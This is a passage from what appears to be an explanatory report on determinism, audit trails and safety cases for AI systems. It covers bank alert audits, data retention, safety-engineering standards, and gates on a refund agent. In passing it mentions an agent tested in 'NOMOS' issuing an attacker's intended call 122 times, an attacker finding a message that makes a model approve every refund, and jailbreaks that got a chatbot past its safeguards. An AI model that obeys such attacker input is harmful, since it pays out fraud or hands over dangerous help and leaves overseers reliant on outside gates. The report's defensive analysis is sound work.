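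Solozobov counts how many of six kinds of evidence each of four designs produces without extra logging software. These kinds include the logic, boundary and context of the decision, and any human override. Fixed rules produce five, a learned model combined with fixed rules produces three, a learned model with a human reviewer produces one, and a group of cooperating AI agents produces none. The model with fixed rules produces more evidence than the model with a human reviewer because the rules have explicit thresholds and record why they sent a case to staff, while a reviewer may override the model without giving a reason.

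These scores are Solozobov's judgments about types of system, not measurements of real ones. The zero applies only to agents that divide up work and delegate it to one another, and excludes simpler agents with a fixed set of actions. The delegating agents score zero partly because they sample their outputs at random. An operator could remove that obstacle by running open models on a deterministic server and recording the seeds, but it would still be hard to tell which agent had made the decision.

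### A retired model and a dismissed alert

Suppose that on 7 April 2026 a bank's software flags a customer who has deposited $9,000 in cash on each of three days. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so a series of deposits just below that amount can mean someone is avoiding a report. The bank's written rule requires an investigator to look at every such series unless the customer's file documents a cash business. A language model on a provider's servers reads the alert and the file, and dismisses the alert with the note "Restaurant, cash takings expected". The provider withdraws the model in June. In October an auditor asks whether the dismissal was proper.

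What the auditor can find out depends on what the bank kept:

| Question | Only the line "alert dismissed" | Full trace | Full trace and a copy of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone compute the result again? | No | No | Yes, if the other conditions also match |
| Can someone reconstruct the decision? | No, only its outcome | Yes | Yes |
| Did the same rule apply to everyone? | No | Yes, if the traces of similar alerts also survive | Yes, on the same condition |

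The last column is rarely available for a hosted model, because customers do not receive the weights. The bank could send the saved alert to the provider's newer model, but that would test only the newer model. If that model escalated the alert, the auditor would learn only that the two models differ or that the newer one varies between runs, not whether the April decision followed the rule.

With a full trace, the auditor can read the file as the model received it. If the file contains a restaurant licence, the exception applied and the dismissal followed the rule.

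The decision may still have been wrong if, for example, the customer sold the restaurant in February and nobody updated the file. Solozobov gives a similar example. A transaction that should receive a risk score of 0.85 receives 0.62 because the data are out of date, so it is not reviewed. Rerunning the model on the saved data would give the same score. The trace accurately records what the system received, so the auditor can find the error only by checking the data against another source, such as the business register.

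Solozobov also points out that errors of this kind leave little evidence. An escalated alert produces a case file and an investigator's report, but a wrongly dismissed alert looks the same in the archive as a correctly dismissed one. An auditor who examines only the escalated alerts will miss the wrongly dismissed ones.

For the third question, the auditor collects all 200 alerts of the same type from that quarter and can use ordinary code to apply the written rule to the recorded facts. Suppose 60 customers had a documented cash business, so the other 140 alerts should have gone to investigators. If only 131 did, the bank broke its own rule nine times. The auditor can establish this without running any model, and the finding holds whether or not the restaurant owner's alert was one of the nine.

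This works because the rule is precise. If the rule had been "investigate anything that looks suspicious", no code could sort the 200 alerts, and the auditor would have to ask experienced staff to judge them again.

No single law or guidance document guarantees that the bank kept what the auditor needs. The AI Act's high-risk list covers credit scoring but exempts systems for detecting financial fraud, so the bank could argue that its alert model is not high-risk. If the model were high-risk and the duties already applied, the six-month minimum for keeping its logs would end on 7 October. Article 19, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires a retention period that suits the system's purpose, which may be longer, and financial institutions must keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial law already requires. In the US, the 2026 guidance excludes the model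 because it is generative. Even if the guidance covered it, the bank would no longer be expected to list the model after retiring it.

The transaction records are much more likely to survive, because the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, calls on countries to make banks keep them for at least five years. The auditor could therefore confirm the three deposits from the bank's ledger, but could not tell from it which version of the customer's file the model read.

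### Does an audit need the model to run again?

Some engineers think a decision cannot be audited unless it can be repeated. Kaptein and colleagues argue for deterministic gates partly on this basis. The usual reply is that complete records are enough. When a court reviews a loan officer's decision, it reads the file and questions the officer, but does not expect her to repeat the decision.

The reply is convincing for questions about what happened.

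Records are weaker evidence when the auditor doubts that they are true. Suppose an employee dismissed the alert to protect a friend, then wrote the note and entered the model as its author. A hash chain would prove only that nobody had changed the entry since. If the auditor has the model and can match the original conditions, running it on the saved input could expose the lie. Even a check that allows for rounding differences might expose it, because text written by a person would often contain tokens that the model gives a very low score. The auditor could also detect the fraud without a rerun by checking independent records, such as the provider's own log of requests.

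A trace also can't show what the system would have done in a different case. An auditor may want to know whether the model would have dismissed the alert if the customer had a foreign name. To find out, the auditor has to change the name and run the model again, but the model doesn't have to be deterministic. The auditor can run each version 100 times and compare the results. If the model dismisses the alert 60 times with one name and 35 times with the other, the name almost certainly matters, even though any single answer might change on a rerun. Retirement of the model is a much bigger obstacle to this test than randomness, because the auditor can't run a model that is no longer available.

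For the gate and the other ordinary code, a bank can store each version of its rules and the facts they used at little cost, and an auditor can then recompute every permission and refusal exactly. Preserving the language model as well is more expensive. The case for doing so is strongest when outsiders have reason to distrust the records or when the written rule leaves much to the model's judgment. A bank that uses a hosted model can't preserve it, so it would have to run tests such as the change of name before the provider retires the model, and keep the results.

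### Limits on keeping the inputs

A complete trace of the dismissed alert contains the customer's name, deposits and business records, and perhaps the names of people who sent him money. EU data protection law lets an organisation keep personal data only as long as needed for the purpose it is used for. The AI Act does not override this limit, because the six-month minimum retention period in Article 19 applies unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise.

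A bank can keep less data, but each way of doing so rules out some checks. Suppose it stores only the facts that its rule uses, such as three deposits of $9,000 each and a documented cash business. Code could still check whether the bank applied the rule to all 200 alerts, but nobody could reproduce the model's output or see what else in the file might have influenced it. If the bank also deletes names and nationalities, the auditor can no longer compare how it treated different groups, which may be the comparison that matters most to the customers.

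Alternatively, the bank could delete the input and keep its hash. If the customer later produces a copy of the file, the bank can use the hash to check whether it is the one the model read. But a hash of a short input is easy to reverse by guessing. A computer can try all one million possible amounts between one cent and $10,000 in about a second. The bank can prevent this by adding a long secret random value to the input before computing the hash.

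Kroll and colleagues propose a method that can answer the third question without revealing the inputs. Before it decides any case, the organisation publishes a cryptographic commitment to its rule, which keeps the rule secret but prevents the organisation from changing it. For each decision, it then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that lets an outsider verify that the committed rule produced this result from the customer's data, without disclosing the rule or the data. The decision must be reproducible, because the proof treats it as a function of its inputs, which have to include any random numbers. The method suits a short rule about cash deposits, but such proofs still take a great deal of computation for a large language model, and they would not reveal that the customer had sold his restaurant.

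## What has determinism meant in safety engineering?

Engineers who build aircraft, car brakes and nuclear plants used the word "deterministic" long before language models existed. They apply it to a program's outputs, its timing, the way a fault causes a failure, and a method of analysing accidents. Only the first use means that the same input gives the same result.

A trained neural network can be very hard to approve even if its outputs are deterministic. Confidence in conventional safety software depends heavily on tracing each requirement to the code that implements it, and a network has no such code.

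### Outputs and timing

A pressure controller is functionally deterministic if the same readings, in the same internal state, always produce the same command. This makes tests informative, because a controller that opens a relief valve at 81 bar in a test will open it whenever it receives that reading in the same state.

Timing determinism means that the response always arrives within a known time limit. An airbag that inflates a second late is useless, even if the command was correct. The response time can vary within that limit. For example, a program that always takes between 2 and 8 milliseconds meets a 10-millisecond deadline.

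To check that code will meet a deadline, engineers estimate its worst-case execution time, the longest it can take on given hardware. Suppose a loop runs at most 100 times, and each pass takes 10 microseconds if its data are in the processor's fast cache memory and 50 if they are not. The worst case is 5 milliseconds, but a thousand test runs might all finish in about 1 millisecond because the data happened to be in the cache. Engineers therefore analyse the code and the processor to find an upper limit, instead of relying on measurements alone.

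Many image-recognition networks suit this kind of analysis because they perform the same number of calculations for every image. A language model's running time depends on how many tokens it generates. If each token takes at most 20 milliseconds and the operator caps answers at 500 tokens, an answer takes at most 10 seconds. An agent also needs a cap on its model calls and a time limit on each tool call.

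### Failures with a fixed cause

Safety standards divide failures into random and systematic ones. *Safety assurance under uncertainty* (Burton, 2022) describes this division in ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. Random errors occur in hardware, while systematic errors can occur in both hardware and software.

A valve seal wearing out is a random failure. Nobody knows when a particular seal will fail, but an engineer can test a thousand of them and estimate the rate. A systematic failure comes from a mistake, for example in the design, and happens again whenever the same triggering conditions occur. IEC 61508, a general standard for functional safety, defines it as a failure related deterministically to a cause, which only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or something similar can eliminate. Failures caused by software bugs are deterministic in this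 sense.

Duplicating equipment protects well against random failures. If each of two pumps has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during an emergency, and the failures are independent, both fail one time in a million. Two computers running the same program give no such protection against a bug. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the backup navigation computer shut down when a number became too large for the space reserved for it. The main computer shut down for the same reason 72 milliseconds later, and the rocket was lost. The code came from Ariane 4, whose flight path had never produced such a large number.

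Software doesn't wear out, so engineers can't predict its failures from a wear rate. Safety standards instead regulate how engineers develop software. IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels from 1 to 4, and a higher level usually means stricter design rules, more testing and more redundancy. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives traffic lights as a possible example of level 1 and fly-by-wire flight controls as an example of level 4.

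### Deterministic safety analysis in nuclear regulation

In nuclear regulation, engineers doing a "deterministic safety analysis" select a set of severe events, such as a break in a main coolant pipe, and assume that each one happens, however unlikely. They usually add unfavourable assumptions, such as a safety pump failing to start, and calculate whether the plant would stay within its limits. Probabilistic analysis instead estimates how often each chain of events would occur.

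The selected events are meant to bound the others, so that a plant that survives them also survives milder ones. Choosing them takes care because a small leak can be harder to handle in some respects than a large break. With a small leak, the reactor stays at high pressure, and only some pumps can force water into it.

The calculation may even use random numbers. In one accepted method, engineers run a simulation 59 times, drawing uncertain quantities at random each time, and compare the highest fuel temperature with the limit. The chance that at least one run falls among the hottest 5% of possible results is

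1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95

Repeating the analysis with new random numbers would give a slightly different temperature. Engineers still call the analysis deterministic because it assumes the accident happens.

An analyst could study the refund agent the same way, by assuming the model requests the largest possible refund all day and checking that the gate stops the total at $1,000. The result doesn't depend on whether the model gives the same output for the same input.

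### Why fixed weights are not enough

A network with fixed weights always gives the same image the same label, as long as the hardware and software add numbers in the same order.

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), states that AI components, like any software, consistently give the same output for the same input. It suggests using an AI system to check an operator's decisions in monotonous work, with the operator deciding when the two disagree. The claim about consistent outputs is reasonable for a small network on dedicated hardware, but too broad for the hosted language models that the report also discusses, whose outputs can vary even at temperature zero.

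Even where the statement is true, it covers only a small part of what engineers rely on. Suppose a requirement says that a relief valve must open when the pressure exceeds 80 bar. In a conventional program, one line carries this out:

```
if pressure > 80: open_valve()
```

A reviewer can check the line of code against the requirement and see that nothing else in the program affects the valve. The reviewer can then learn a lot from tests at 79, 80 and 81 bar about how the program behaves at every other pressure.

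A network trained on 100,000 past readings might pass the same three tests, but no particular weight would implement the requirement. The network could still keep the valve shut at 95 bar when the water is unusually cold, and a reviewer couldn't discover this by reading the weights. Adelard notes that AI components have shown defects far from the boundaries where testers would expect them.

Engineers use neural networks for tasks such as finding people in images, where they can't write down the correct answer for every input. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022) explains that engineers can specify a conventional program by giving the output for each input or by stating the rules it must follow. Developers of a learned model instead choose a data set and a training objective, which specify its behavior only implicitly.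 Engineers may therefore require a system to detect people in wheelchairs but train the model on data that contain no pictures of them.

The table compares the two kinds of component, mostly on the basis of Adelard's account:

| What engineers want | Conventional controller | Network with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Same output for the same input | Yes, if the state is also the same | Yes, if the numerical conditions are also the same |
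| Each requirement traced to its implementation | Yes | No |
| Tests that support conclusions about untested inputs | Often, because reviewers can follow the logic | Rarely, because behaviour between test points can be irregular |
| A local repair for a known error | Usually | No, because retraining can change the output for any input |

The loss of traceability matters because testing can't easily make up for it. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. Developers of conventional software can't test for that long either, so they also rely on specifications, reviews and analysis to support such claims.

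The National Academies report makes a similar point about error rates. Image-recognition researchers consider a 5% error rate excellent on a well-known benchmark, while critical subsystems may need failure rates below 10⁻⁹. The report calls this gap essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts errors per image and the second usually counts dangerous failures per hour. At a 5% error rate, a system that labels 30 camera images a second would produce 5,400 wrong labels an hour. Many of these would be harmless, and the system could correct some by comparing successive images, but the gap would still be enormous.

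### Treating systematic failures as random

A fixed network's errors are systematic in principle, since the same input triggers the same error every time. But nobody can list all the inputs that trigger them, so Adelard considers it more practical to treat the failures as random and estimate how often they occur.

This approach needs care because the failure rate depends on the inputs as well as the network. Suppose a network misses pedestrians in 1% of test images, and every miss occurs when the sun is low. Someone who drives west every evening may experience many misses and someone who commutes at noon may experience none, whereas a worn seal would not fail only for certain commuters.

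Duplicating the network also works differently from duplicating a pump, because two copies of the network miss the same pedestrian if they receive the same image. Developers could train a second version on the same data in a different order, but Adelard points out that the effect is unpredictable and that each version needs its own tests. A second version would not help if the training data were wrong or the requirements incomplete, because both versions would have the same problem.

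### What standards and regulators say about learned components

Most of the recent documents on learned components are guidance, proposals or preliminary specifications:

| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Guidance, published in March 2024 |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 03 | Draft, published on 3 June 2026; comments closed on 12 August |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposed specifications, published on 10 November 2025 |
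| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Published as a preliminary specification |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 | Published as a technical report, which sets no requirements |
| Adelard's report for ONR | Final version dated 4 March 2026; a consultant's report, not a regulation |

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest towards binding rules. NASA slides from May 2021 list the challenges that EASA's first guidance addressed, including a lack of predictability, which the slides attribute to the statistical nature and complexity of learned models. This concern applies even to a model that always gives the same output for the same input.

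In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) says that breaking requirements down into smaller ones, as engineers do for conventional systems, may not fully describe a learned system's behaviour. It asks for evidence that the system performs its intended function within a declared range of operating conditions, including robustness tests, version control and monitoring in use. The paper does not mention determinism or repeatable outputs.

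Under it, a tool may not need approval if people or other software fully and independently verify everything the tool produces. A language model could therefore draft a maintenance schedule differently each time, as long as an engineer verifies the whole schedule before anyone uses it. If the organisation relies on the schedule without that check, the tool needs approval at a level that matches the risk.

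Issue 02 covers AI that assists people and AI that works with them under their oversight. EASA's draft of Issue 03 extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the human user may be absent, and to reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. The agency already applies its earlier guidance to individual products through special conditions, which are requirements for designs that the existing rules don't adequately cover. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's consultation text *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* proposes a special condition that cites the first issue of EASA's guidance.

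NPA 2025-07 would turn the guidance into detailed specifications. EASA wrote it in response to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 15, which requires systems to "perform consistently". The proposal covers supervised learning (from labelled examples) and unsupervised learning (from unlabelled data), according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

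ISO/PAS 8800, which applies to road vehicles, covers three causes of unsafe behaviour in AI components: random hardware errors, systematic errors and insufficient outputs. The last category is needed because a network can run exactly as built and still fail to recognise a pedestrian.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers functional safety and AI across industries. It sorts AI technology into three classes according to whether engineers can assess it with existing safety standards, need additional methods, or have no adequate method. ISO and IEC planned to follow it with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification that would set requirements. According to the National Academies, the committee responsible for many of these standards acknowledges that many current safety standards don't directly address machine learning, and some forbid certain uses of it. Techniques for preventing systematic failures generally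 rely on a written specification, so engineers can't simply apply them to learned components.

### What freezing a model secures

A common response is to approve only models that stop learning before use. Adelard assumes such models in almost all of its report. If a system kept learning during operation, its developers would have to show that every change it might make to its own behaviour was safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. The 2021 NASA slides also focus mainly on networks trained in advance.

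Freezing the weights means the model in operation is the one the engineers tested. If it makes a mistake, they can examine the exact model that made it, and if a new version performs badly, they can restore the old one. Frozen weights can also make outputs repeatable when the software and hardware are fixed too.

A small change in the input can still change the answer, as it did with reworded prompts. The National Academies report shows a picture of a school bus that a network labels correctly. After a change too small for people to see, the network labels the picture an ostrich.

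The world around the model can change too. If a network detects leaks from photographs of grey pipes and the plant then paints the pipes green, the old test results no longer show how well the network works, even though its weights are the same. Similarly, Ariane 5 reused unchanged code that had worked on an earlier rocket, and the code failed. Adelard therefore wants engineers to review their evidence after changes to other components or the operating environment, even if the model itself has not changed.

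Correcting a frozen model takes a lot of work. In conventional software, engineers can often work out which parts a change affects and retest those. Any change to a model's training is likely to require full revalidation, according to Adelard, because even a different order of training data can produce a significantly different model. Developers also need to record the data, the training process and the final weights so that they can reproduce the system. This reproducibility of the build is separate from whether the finished model gives the same answer to the same input.

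### Agents that change after approval

Freezing the weights does less to keep behaviour constant in an agent built on a language model, because much of the agent's behaviour depends on text it receives during operation. Suppose a plant uses an agent to read sensor alarms and recommend repairs, and it approves the agent and freezes its weights in January. In March, an operator tells the agent to ignore sensor 12, which is faulty, and the agent saves a note. The plant replaces the sensor in April, but in May the agent reads its old note and ignores a real alarm from the new sensor.

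The agent has learned something after approval, even though its weights haven't changed. Adelard's objection to continuous learning therefore applies to the agent's memory, so someone would have to show that the agent stays safe whatever notes it accumulates. The plant could avoid having to show this by erasing the memory after each task, but the agent would then also forget useful information.

Tools can change an agent's abilities just as much. If the plant adds a tool that lets the agent order repairs directly, a recommendation that an engineer used to review can now send a worker to the wrong pump. A supplier might also change a tool's pressure units without telling the plant.

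The plant may not control the weights. A provider can replace or withdraw a hosted model at a few months' notice, while a nuclear plant may operate for decades. A new version counts as a new model and would need full revalidation. Adelard expects that people will have to review most test cases for such systems, because no program can reliably judge the answers. Reviewing 2,000 cases at three minutes each would take 100 hours per update.

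An operator can reduce these changes by running an open model on its own servers and keeping the prompt, tools and memory unchanged. The documents in the table don't yet contain a settled process for approving agents of this kind. EASA listed large language models among the "emerging technologies" for discussion at its September event.

Engineers can still use conventional assurance for the ordinary code around the model, and the runtime assurance designs described earlier rely on this. One line of the gate enforces the $100 refund limit, and tests at $100.00 and $100.01 check it. Adelard likewise accepts that an AI component may be usable if, even when it fails, its outputs stay within a region known to be safe. Kroll and Berzins call this a strong kind of claim, but warn that it rests on assumptions that are hard to validate and may change. For example, if the shop starts selling in Britain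 and the payment service pays refunds in the customer's currency, the unchanged gate will permit a refund of £100, which is more than $100.

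## What does a safety claim establish at each level?

The gate's $100 limit works as intended only while the shop pays every refund in dollars. Engineers record conditions like this in a safety case, next to the claim that depends on them. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes a UK defence standard that defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is "acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment". An agent that is acceptably safe in a kettle shop might not be in a pharmacy.

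### The parts of a safety case

A claim is a statement that the safety case must support, such as "the refund agent never pays out more than $1,000 in a day". The evidence for it might be a review of the gate's code, tests with daily totals of $1,000.00 and $1,000.01, and network settings that block every other route to the payment service. The argument connects the evidence to the claim. In this example, the argument is that every payment passes through the gate, which rejects any refund that would take the day's total above $1,000. An assumption is something the argument relies on without proving, for example that the total comes from the payment service's own records.

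*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as "structured, defensible arguments". Reviewers can test whether an argument is defensible by looking for defeaters, possible facts that would undermine it. Some defeaters make the claim false, as in the earlier example of a gate that checks two requests at the same moment against the same total. Others only remove support for a claim that may still be true, as when a reviewer learns that the tests ran on last month's version of the gate. The engineers can respond by changing the system, collecting new evidence or narrowing the claim.

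Habli and Hawkins work at the University of York, and the name of their method stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". It divides a safety case into linked arguments. For the refund agent, these would cover:

- ethics, such as whether customers who write poor English get fewer of the refunds they are owed
- the whole system, including its hazards, the gate and the staff who handle escalated cases
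- any model trained for one purpose, such as a network that recognises cracks in photographs
- the general-purpose language model, including any dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them

The model's requirements come from the system's. In one York example, a satellite carries a neural network that detects wildfires. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire, so the system must identify 95% of the active fires in its images, locate each to within 200 metres and report it within three hours of its start. A separate confidence argument has to justify these figures. A network could meet all three requirements even if it sometimes gave different answers for the same image.

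The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957, and other industries followed, often after disasters of their own. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that writing a safety case can become a paperwork exercise, a problem highlighted by the review of the 2006 crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod. They also report critics' complaint that little robust evidence shows safety cases work as a method of regulation. A well-organised safety case is therefore not in itself evidence of safety.

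### Rewriting "the system is deterministic, therefore safe"

Suppose a vendor sells the refund agent with the sentence "the system is deterministic, therefore safe". A reviewer can't look for evidence until someone says which property "deterministic" refers to. At the three levels, the sentence could mean:

1. **Repeatability (model level).** If the model receives the same text twice, with the same weights, settings, seed, software and hardware, it returns the same tokens both times.
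2. **Permitted set (decision level).** Whatever the model outputs, the agent only looks up the customer's own order, pays a refund within the order's price, the $100 limit and the $1,000 daily total, or escalates the case.
3. **Traceability (action level).** For every action the agent has carried out, the shop's records show what the model received and proposed, which rule permitted the action and what effect it had.

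In symbols, where ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is", the claims are:

∀x ∀i, j: yᵢ(x) = yⱼ(x)

∀s ∀y: a(s, y) ∈ σ(s)

∀a ∃r: r records a

In the first line, yᵢ(x) is the model's output for input x in run i, with all other conditions fixed. In the second, a(s, y) is any action the system carries out in state s after the model outputs y, and σ(s) is the set of permitted actions. In the third, a is an action that has already happened and r is a record.

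None of these statements contains the word "safe". *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that assert safety directly from claims that safety holds only under specific constraints. The vendor's sentence asserts safety directly. The rewritten claims are narrower, and each has its own conditions:

| | Repeatability | Permitted set | Traceability |
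|---|---|---|---|
| What it quantifies over | All pairs of runs with the same input and conditions | All model outputs, in every state the system can reach | All actions carried out so far, while the records last |
| Evidence it needs | A deterministic server design, and reruns under different loads that match bit for bit | A review or proof of the gate's code, tests at the limits, and a check that no other route reaches the payment service | A log that matches the payment service's ledger in both directions, with its hashes stored elsewhere |
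| Assumptions | The model, software, hardware and full input text stay the same | The rules are right, the state is read correctly, and the service does what the gate approved | The ledger is complete, and nobody altered the log before its hashes left the company |
| Defeaters | A provider's update, or a prompt that includes the time of day | A second payment route, an out-of-date total, or a crash that lets a call through | A payment with no log entry, or a log entry with no payment |
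| What it leaves open | Whether any output is right, and what the model does with untested inputs | Whether a permitted action is the right one | Whether anyone reads the records in time, and whether they can undo the harm |

Repeatability makes faults easier to find. But an engineer who reproduces and fixes a wrong refund on ticket 2,114 still doesn't know what the agent will do with ticket 2,115, even if the two tickets differ by only a comma.

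The permitted-set claim rules out hazards that consist of a forbidden action, such as a $5,000 refund or a refund on another customer's order. The developer can only forbid actions that someone has thought of.

Traceability helps staff detect errors, correct them and establish who was responsible, but it does not prevent errors by itself. If the agent emails a customer's address to a stranger, a perfect record will show when it did so, but the stranger will still have the address.

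### What 3,000 clean tests show

None of the three claims says how often the agent makes the right choice among its permitted actions. To estimate that, the shop has to test the agent. Suppose testers run it on 3,000 tickets and count a failure whenever it pays a refund that the shop's written policy forbids. They find none. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives

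p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

If the true rate were above 0.1%, the testers would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure, so they can report with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. When there are no failures, as here, dividing 3 by the number of trials quickly gives the same bound. With one failure, the bound would have been about 0.16%.

A rate of 0.1% may still be too high, since a shop that receives 3,000 messages a month would issue about three forbidden refunds each month. In a post on safety cases, the AI company Anthropic describes a safety case's ideal conclusion as a bound on the probability of catastrophe. As with conventional safety software, tests alone can't support a very low bound.

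The calculation depends on what counts as a trial. Sending one prompt 3,000 times to a bitwise-deterministic model under the same conditions gives only one observation, and a single success rules out only failure rates above 95% for customers' messages in general. If the model samples, 3,000 repeats with different seeds bound the failure rate on that prompt, but the agent could still fail half the time on a different prompt.

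| Test with no failures | Independent observations | What it bounds at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt 3,000 times, deterministic model | 1 | Almost nothing beyond that prompt |
| One prompt 3,000 times, sampling model | 3,000 of that prompt | Failure rate on that prompt, below 0.1% |
| 300 real tickets ten times each, deterministic model | 300 | Average failure rate in real use, below 1% |
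| 3,000 real tickets once each, either model | 3,000 | Average failure rate in real use, below 0.1% |

For the last two rows, the testers must draw the tickets at random from real use. An employee who invents tickets may leave out the long, angry and confused ones that customers send. Habli and colleagues show that even the ranking of image-recognition networks can depend on the conditions, because the best network on clear images was not always the best on images with added haze.

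OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case where this kind of coverage failed. While staff were using a model trained for long tasks, the company saw new kinds of failure that its earlier tests had missed, and it paused access. OpenAI concludes that a test is most useful when it reflects both the distribution and the length of real runs. It then built new tests from the failures it had observed. Such tests are good for finding faults, but a perfect score on them doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary use, because they aren't a random sample of it.

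The same problem arises when a team reuses its tests. Suppose the agent fails on 3 of the 3,000 tickets and the team edits the prompt until all 3,000 pass. The team has fitted the agent to those tickets, so it needs a fresh sample before it can claim a failure rate below 0.1%.

An average failure rate can hide a higher rate among a small group of customers. If one ticket in 500 is in Spanish, a sample of 3,000 contains about six. Six successes out of six show only that the failure rate on Spanish tickets is below 39%. No rate measured on ordinary customers applies to an attacker, who will search for messages that make the system fail and send only those.

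### How the claims combine

Test results support an estimate of losses, while a gate enforces a limit on them. Suppose the shop receives 3,000 messages a month. At the highest failure rate consistent with the 3,000 clean tests, the agent would pay about three forbidden refunds a month, costing at most $300. The gate's daily limit allows losses of up to $30,000 in a 30-day month. The $300 estimate depends on next month's messages resembling the test tickets, but the $30,000 limit holds even if an attacker finds a sentence that makes the model approve every request.

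Traceable actions can reduce the larger figure, but only if people read the records and have the authority to stop the agent. If staff check the refunds against the customers' photographs every Monday and switch the agent off when they find fraud, the attack can last at most a week and cost at most $7,000. If they check every evening, it can cost at most $1,000.

If the model is also repeatable, an engineer can send the attacker's message again, confirm that the model still approves it and then check whether a repair works. Without repeatability, the engineer has to send the message many times before and after the repair and compare the approval rates.

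A strong control at one level can also reduce the evidence needed at another. Habli and colleagues give the example of a drone with an AI component that stabilises its flight. A monitor can block commands for unexpectedly large changes of direction before they reach the propellers, so the AI component contributes less to the risk of a collision and its safety argument may not need to be as strong. Similarly, a shop that can afford to lose $3,000 a month might accept a 1% failure rate from the model, which only 300 trials without a failure would be enough to show.

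Mandl and colleagues combine a fixed check with a record and don't require the model to repeat anything. For each run of their coding agent, they keep a run artifact with four parts:

R = (s⁻, τ, g, s⁺)

The artifact records the accepted state the agent started from, the path it took, the result of the exit check and the new accepted state. If the agent writes different code tomorrow, the artifact still shows how today's version was accepted.

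### Errors in moving between levels

The vendor draws a conclusion about harm from a claim at the model level and skips the steps in between. Inferring that a system is unsafe because its outputs vary is the same mistake, since the refund agent can word every apology differently and still never pay more than $100.

A payment ledger can also look clean when the model has made unsafe choices. In the *NOMOS* tests described earlier, the agent issued the attacker's intended call 122 times, and the gate blocked every one. A ledger of completed actions would have shown no violations. A developer would have been wrong to treat that ledger as evidence that the model could be trusted in a product without a gate. Judging the model's choices requires a record that also includes the calls the gate blocked.

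Making a dangerous output less frequent also does not rule it out. Habli and colleagues describe a learned system that recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, to patients with sepsis. A sudden large change of dose can be dangerous. The original model recommended such a change in 35% of 2,160 cases, whereas clinicians had made one in 3% of them. After the researchers penalised these changes during training, the model still recommended them in 8% of cases, or 170 times.

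A gate could refuse all 170, but it would also refuse the equivalent of the 60 large changes that clinicians made, some of which the patients may have needed. The stronger guarantee at the decision level could therefore harm patients, and only medical evidence can show which design is safer.

Claims about general-purpose models often combine levels implicitly. For example, Google DeepMind defines one dangerous capability as significantly helping a non-expert to develop known biological threats. The harm requires both a model that supplies the knowledge and a person with hostile intentions and the necessary resources. Habli and colleagues, who discuss this definition, argue that safety engineers must separate the technical capability from these facts about the system and society before deciding where each safeguard belongs.

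A move from repeatable outputs to safe ones is sound if someone supplies the missing steps. Suppose the shop replaces free-text messages with a form that offers 12 types of product, 8 faults, 5 price bands and 4 periods since purchase. The model can then receive only

12 × 8 × 5 × 4 = 1,920

different inputs. Staff can run each one once and check every answer. If the model is deterministic and its conditions stay fixed, no customer can receive an answer that staff haven't approved. With a sampling model, staff would have to test each input many times and would still have only a bound on its failure rate. The shop could also store the 1,920 approved answers in a table and stop using the model, which would remove the need to keep its conditions fixed.

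### When the harm is in the text

The refund agent's permitted set covers lookups, refunds and escalations, but not the messages the agent writes to customers. Suppose the agent tells the owner of the cracked kettle that he can seal the crack with glue and keep using it. The agent hasn't paid a forbidden refund or looked up anyone else's order, but the customer may be scalded.

The developer could add "reply to the customer" to the set. The gate could then check the recipient, the length of the reply and any links in it, but not whether the advice is dangerous. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰⁰ different 200-token replies, and no list of rules can reliably separate the safe ones from the unsafe ones.

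One solution is to let the agent choose only from 20 replies that staff have written. This makes the text a bounded action, but the agent may still choose the wrong reply. For example, "Your product is safe to use" is harmless to a customer who asks about a scratched handle but dangerous to one with a cracked kettle. Staff therefore have to write replies that are harmless whichever customer receives them, which makes the agent less helpful.

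If the agent has to write freely, the shop can have a second model or a person check the text. It can also test the agent on 3,000 real tickets and count dangerous advice as a failure. Both approaches give an error rate, not a guarantee. Traceability lets the shop find and warn everyone who received bad advice.

For an ordinary chatbot, nearly all the potential harm is in the text. Habli and colleagues cite a test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet by British and American government institutes before its release. The model could help with potentially harmful requests when testers used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past its safeguards. A rule that the chatbot may only send text to the person who asked would have allowed all of those answers.

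### The levels in OpenAI's safety cases

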